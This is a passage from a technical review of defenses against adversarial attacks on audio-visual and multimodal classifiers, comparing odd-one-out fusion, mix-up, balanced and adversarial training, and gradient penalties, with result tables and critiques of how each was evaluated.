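Of these defenses, this one comes closest to the clean-stream baseline under an attack that ruins the undefended model's accuracy, falling short by 1.5 to 7.8 points. Training on attacks accounts for part of the gain, but learning which stream to leave out evidently adds a lot, since this model's accuracy under a sound attack is more than twice that of the other two models trained on attacks.

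The defense also helped on the film reviews, which have text as a third stream, raising accuracy under a sound attack from 56.92% to 73.18%. A model without sound scored 78.64%.

In the kitchen videos, the odd-one-out network identified 84.7% of attacks on the sound, but it also flagged about a third of the clean clips as attacked. These false alarms did not reduce clean accuracy, perhaps because two streams usually contain enough information. On the film reviews, it identified 95.3% of attacks on the sound and flagged 5% of clean clips. Yang, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the kitchen streams having less information in common.

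The attacker in these tests knew the whole defended model. Because the model blends the fusion networks instead of picking one, gradients can pass through the odd-one-out network. These gradients become very small when that network's confidence is very high, as happened with an overconfident lip reader, so a ten-step PGD attack might miss some perturbations that would succeed. An attack that also targeted the odd-one-out network's raw scores would be a harder test.

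An ordinary audio-visual model may not be able to use this defense because it has only two streams, and a disagreement between two streams doesn't show which one is wrong. Yang, Lin and colleagues say their methods focus on three or more. The kitchen model's third stream, motion, is also less independent than it seems, because software usually computes it from the video frames. Someone who altered the video file would probably change both. This problem doesn't affect the result for attacks on the sound.

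The defense doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but training takes a lot of computation. Yang, Lin and colleagues point out that they don't have to retrain the encoders. This leaves only about 5% of the parameters to train in the film-review model, but 65% in the kitchen model. Each training clip also needs three ten-step attacks, one for each stream, and every step has to run through the encoders even though their weights don't change.

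### Blended clips and attacked clips

Mix-up changes the training data without computing any attacks. It blends two clips and their labels in the same proportion. If a blended clip is 70% siren and 30% pig in both sound and video, the model is trained to give "siren" a probability of 70% and "pig" 30%. This is meant to make the model's output change gradually between classes, so that slightly altering a clip doesn't switch the predicted class.

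Li and colleagues (2022) choose to blend clips from classes with low convexity and high density. Convexity is the share of blends of two feature vectors from a class that the model still assigns to that class, which they estimate from 2,000 random blends. Density measures how tightly packed the clips are in the outer part of the class.

They found that sound classes with higher convexity tended to lose less under attack, and that simple sounds such as sirens and bells were more robust than traffic. But in the same group's earlier test on AudioSet, an attack almost eliminated recognition of change ringing, a form of bell ringing, so this pattern may not hold widely.

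Li and colleagues compared mix-up with adversarial training, which looks for the model weights $\theta$ that do best against the worst perturbation of each clip:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_a+\delta_a,\,x_v+\delta_v),\,y\big).$$

The table shows mean average precision on AudioSet. Here PGD perturbs both streams:

| Training | No attack | Both streams attacked |
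|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.427 | 0.182 |
| Mix-up | 0.424 | 0.234 |
| Adversarial | 0.397 | 0.199 |

Mix-up does better on both measures, and Li and colleagues recommend it as an efficient alternative. On Kinetics-Sounds, it lowered clean accuracy from 86.5% to 85.5% and raised accuracy under attack from 5.0% to 15.2%, so the model still misclassified most attacked clips.

The defended models faced only attacks on both streams at once, so these results don't show whether mix-up protects against a single-stream attack, let alone whether it beats the clean-stream baseline. Mix-up adds nothing to the finished network that would block gradients. Adversarial training's result is more puzzling, because it gained only 0.017 against the kind of attack it is meant to resist. Later tests by other researchers reversed the ranking of the two defenses.

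### Strengthening the neglected stream

Yang, Wei and colleagues' study of modality preference includes one of those tests. Their own method, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training, is meant to correct the imbalance that ordinary joint training produces.

The defense first changes the last layer so that each stream has one unit-length vector per class, at right angles to its vectors for the other classes. A separate weight for each stream and class sets how much that stream counts toward that class. Training can then improve the features and adjust the weights without one change undoing the other.

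Training then has two steps. The first adds a loss that acts mainly on the stream with the smaller margin. If there are only two classes, and the correct one leads by $m_a$ in the sound and $m_v$ in the image, this loss is

$$\log\big(e^{-m_a} + e^{-m_v}\big).$$

For example, if the lead is 4 in the sound and 1 in the image, the image gets about 95% of the correction, whereas ordinary joint training would give both the same small correction. In the second step, Yang, Wei and colleagues adjust only the stream weights, to raise the lower bound on how large a perturbation must be to succeed.

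They compared this with other defenses on their 31-class version of Kinetics-Sounds, using PGD with an L2 budget of 1.0. "Balanced" is their method. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Training | No attack | Sound attacked | Sound missing | Image attacked | Image missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 11.0 | 23.0 | 61.6 | 48.0 |
| Tian and Xu's defense | 62.7 | 31.4 | 23.9 | 57.6 | 46.6 |
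| Mix-up | 66.9 | 14.7 | 25.6 | 62.6 | 45.0 |
| Adversarial | 65.6 | 36.9 | 26.2 | 63.2 | 48.2 |
| Balanced | 75.8 | 32.7 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 56.0 |
| Balanced and adversarial | 76.2 | 46.4 | 62.6 | 69.8 | 54.7 |

Mix-up adds less than 4 points under a sound attack, while adversarial training adds almost 26. Tian and Xu's defense again helps against sound attacks, but here it makes the model slightly worse against image attacks.

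Balancing and adversarial training work best together, raising clean accuracy by 12 points. The model trained with both is 46.4% accurate when the sound is attacked and 62.6% when the sound is missing, so switching the sound off during an attack would gain 16 points. Yang, Wei and colleagues report no image-only model in this comparison, but one could presumably match the 62.6%. None of the defenses in the table comes near that figure under a sound attack.

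Even the undefended model lost less than 3 points under the image attack, so the high scores in that column aren't evidence that a defense works.

Balancing doesn't always add much. On VGGSound, a larger collection of clips, PGD on both streams cut the ordinary model's accuracy to 5.6%. Balancing alone raised it to 12.4%, adversarial training alone to 40.9%, and the two together to 41.4%. In a transformer that mixes sound and image before the last layer, the first training step raised accuracy under a sound attack only from 22.8% to 23.7%. Yang, Wei and colleagues left out the second step for this model because their analysis assumes separate streams.

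The balanced model is an ordinary network once trained, so standard PGD can compute gradients through it. The method is designed to raise a certified bound, but the accuracies above are not certified.

### Training against stronger attacks

The attacks used in adversarial training limit how well it works. Zhang, Liang and colleagues designed two attacks for audio-visual models and then trained models to resist them.

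The temporal invariance attack exploits redundancy over time. A dog that barks for six seconds provides much the same evidence in every second, and other models probably rely on the same lasting cues. The attack therefore looks for perturbations that make the features steady over time. At each moment $t$, let $\bar g_a(t)$ and $\bar g_v(t)$ be the averages of the sound and video features. The attack tries to lower

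$$\mathcal{L}_R = \operatorname{Var}_t\,\bar g_a(t) + \operatorname{Var}_t\,\bar g_v(t).$$

It also scales, masks, blurs or mixes the inputs at random while computing the gradients, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on small details.

The misalignment attack lowers the cosine similarity $\mathcal{L}_M$ between the sound features and the video features, which makes the two streams seem to come from different events. Zhang, Liang and colleagues had noticed that attacks which transferred better also left the two sets of features less similar. The combined attack is

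$$\max_{\delta_a,\,\delta_v}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_R - \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_M ,$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each goal. Computed on one Kinetics-Sounds classifier, it fooled eight classifiers, including the original, 95.2% of the time on average. On MIT-MUSIC, the average was 97.1%, compared with 85.1% for the best earlier method.

Adversarial training with such attacks takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training if each model update uses ten attack steps. Zhang, Liang and colleagues reduce this by dividing each clip into segments, computing one perturbation per segment from a sample of its frames, and applying it to the whole segment. If the sample is a fifth of the frames, and the computation for each attack step is proportional to the number of frames, the total falls from eleven times that of ordinary training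 to about three. Larger samples gave somewhat better protection but took longer.

One defense also varies the difficulty of training in cycles. Early in a cycle, the attack takes few steps and the training procedure switches off few units of the fusion layer, then both numbers rise. In a test on one model, a constant setting of 20% for sampling and switching off improved the defense rate by 3.8%, and varying the setting in cycles added up to 1.4% more.

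In their final comparison, Zhang, Liang and colleagues ran the combined attack with full access to the defended models. The methods that used adversarial training beat Tian and Xu's defense and mix-up by 10.9%. Zhang, Liang and colleagues' own training method beat the runner-up, the balanced adversarial training of Yang, Wei and colleagues, by 2.28% on average.

The first gap supports the retest on Kinetics-Sounds, where adversarial training also did far better than mix-up. The second is less convincing. Their method trained on the same kind of attack used in the test, while standard adversarial training used PGD, so part of the lead may come from training on that kind of attack. On MIT-MUSIC, the lead was 2.2%, or about 3 of the 137 test videos. Both gaps are differences between attack success rates, so they don't show how often the attack still works.

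This attack always perturbs both streams, so the comparison has no clean-stream baseline for a defended model to beat.

### Penalizing sensitivity

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues start from their measure of vulnerability, which multiplies the size of a stream's features by the size of the loss gradient. Their training method adds a penalty on the gradient alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta\sum_m \lVert\nabla_{x_m}\mathcal{L}\rVert_F .$$

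Here $x_m$ is the features of stream $m$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a smaller gradient, a small change in the features raises the loss less. They combined the penalty with four versions of fast adversarial training, which saves time by computing each training attack in a single step.

The table shows the percentage of clips that the models classified correctly both before and after PGD perturbed every stream. The budget $\lambda$ was 0.5 for attacks on the features and 0.1 for attacks on the inputs.

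| Fast training method | CMU-MOSEI features: no penalty | CMU-MOSEI features: penalty | CMU-MOSEI inputs: penalty | AVMNIST features: no penalty | AVMNIST features: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.76 | 68.49 | 9.58 | 1.78 | 3.08 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.77 | 68.58 | 50.03 | 0.35 | 11.08 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.79 | 67.46 | 39.33 | 1.22 | 4.50 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.73 | 65.58 | 53.67 | 1.17 | 5.70 |

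The penalty helps with every training method when the attacker perturbs the features. But on AVMNIST, the only one of the three datasets with just sound and images, even the best model's accuracy under attack is barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. That model's clean accuracy also fell from 67.72% to 62.16%. In their abstract, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues highlight improvements of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 points. These are the largest for each dataset and come from different combinations of training method and attack.

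A model that is robust to changes in its features may not be robust to changes in its inputs. With FGSM-RS and the penalty, the model correctly classified 68.49% of the CMU-MOSEI clips when the features were attacked, but only 9.58% when the inputs were attacked. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that their input attack may produce values no real recording would contain, so the lower figures may understate the model's robustness.

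They also give a clear example of false robustness. When they penalized the product of gradient and feature size, between 72.80% and 75.83% of the CMU-MOSEI clips survived the attack on the features, more than with their own method. Only between 2.76% and 29.51% survived the attack on the inputs. This is probably because the feature attack's budget is proportional to the features' size, so training can reduce the permitted perturbation by shrinking the features.

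The attacker in these tests had access to the model's gradients, and some attacks also put more of the budget into the most vulnerable streams. Those attacks lowered the FGSM-RS result from 68.49% to 64.91%. A penalty on gradients could mislead an attacker who follows them, but PGD did only slightly more damage than a single FGSM step, so comparing the two doesn't show whether this happened. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help check. In a separate test on single streams, the penalty mainly improved the results for the most vulnerable ones. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't compare those results with models trained on only the clean streams. The penalty adds little training time.

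### The defenses side by side

The baseline column in this table refers to single-stream attacks that do serious damage to an undefended model.

| Defense | Did the attacker know it? | Were gradients usable? | Did it beat the clean-stream baseline? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar features and memory bank (Tian and Xu) | Had the model's gradients, but perhaps not through the memory bank | At least partly | No, under MIM on all three collections | A minimization for each stream of every clip |
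| Odd-one-out fusion (Yang, Lin and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but possibly faint | No, by 1.5 to 7.8 points on kitchen verbs | Three attacks per training clip, and a third stream |
| Mix-up (Li and colleagues) | Yes, through PGD on the trained model | Probably | Not tested on single-stream attacks | Up to 1 point of clean accuracy |
| Balanced and adversarial training (Yang, Wei and colleagues) | Yes, through PGD on the trained model | Probably | No, 46.4% under a sound attack against 62.6% without sound | Computing attacks during training |
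| Segment-based adversarial training (Zhang, Liang and colleagues) | Yes | Probably | Not tested on single-stream attacks | Computing attacks, reduced by sampling frames |
| Gradient penalty (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | Probably, but not checked without gradients | No baseline reported | Up to 5.6 points of clean accuracy on AVMNIST |
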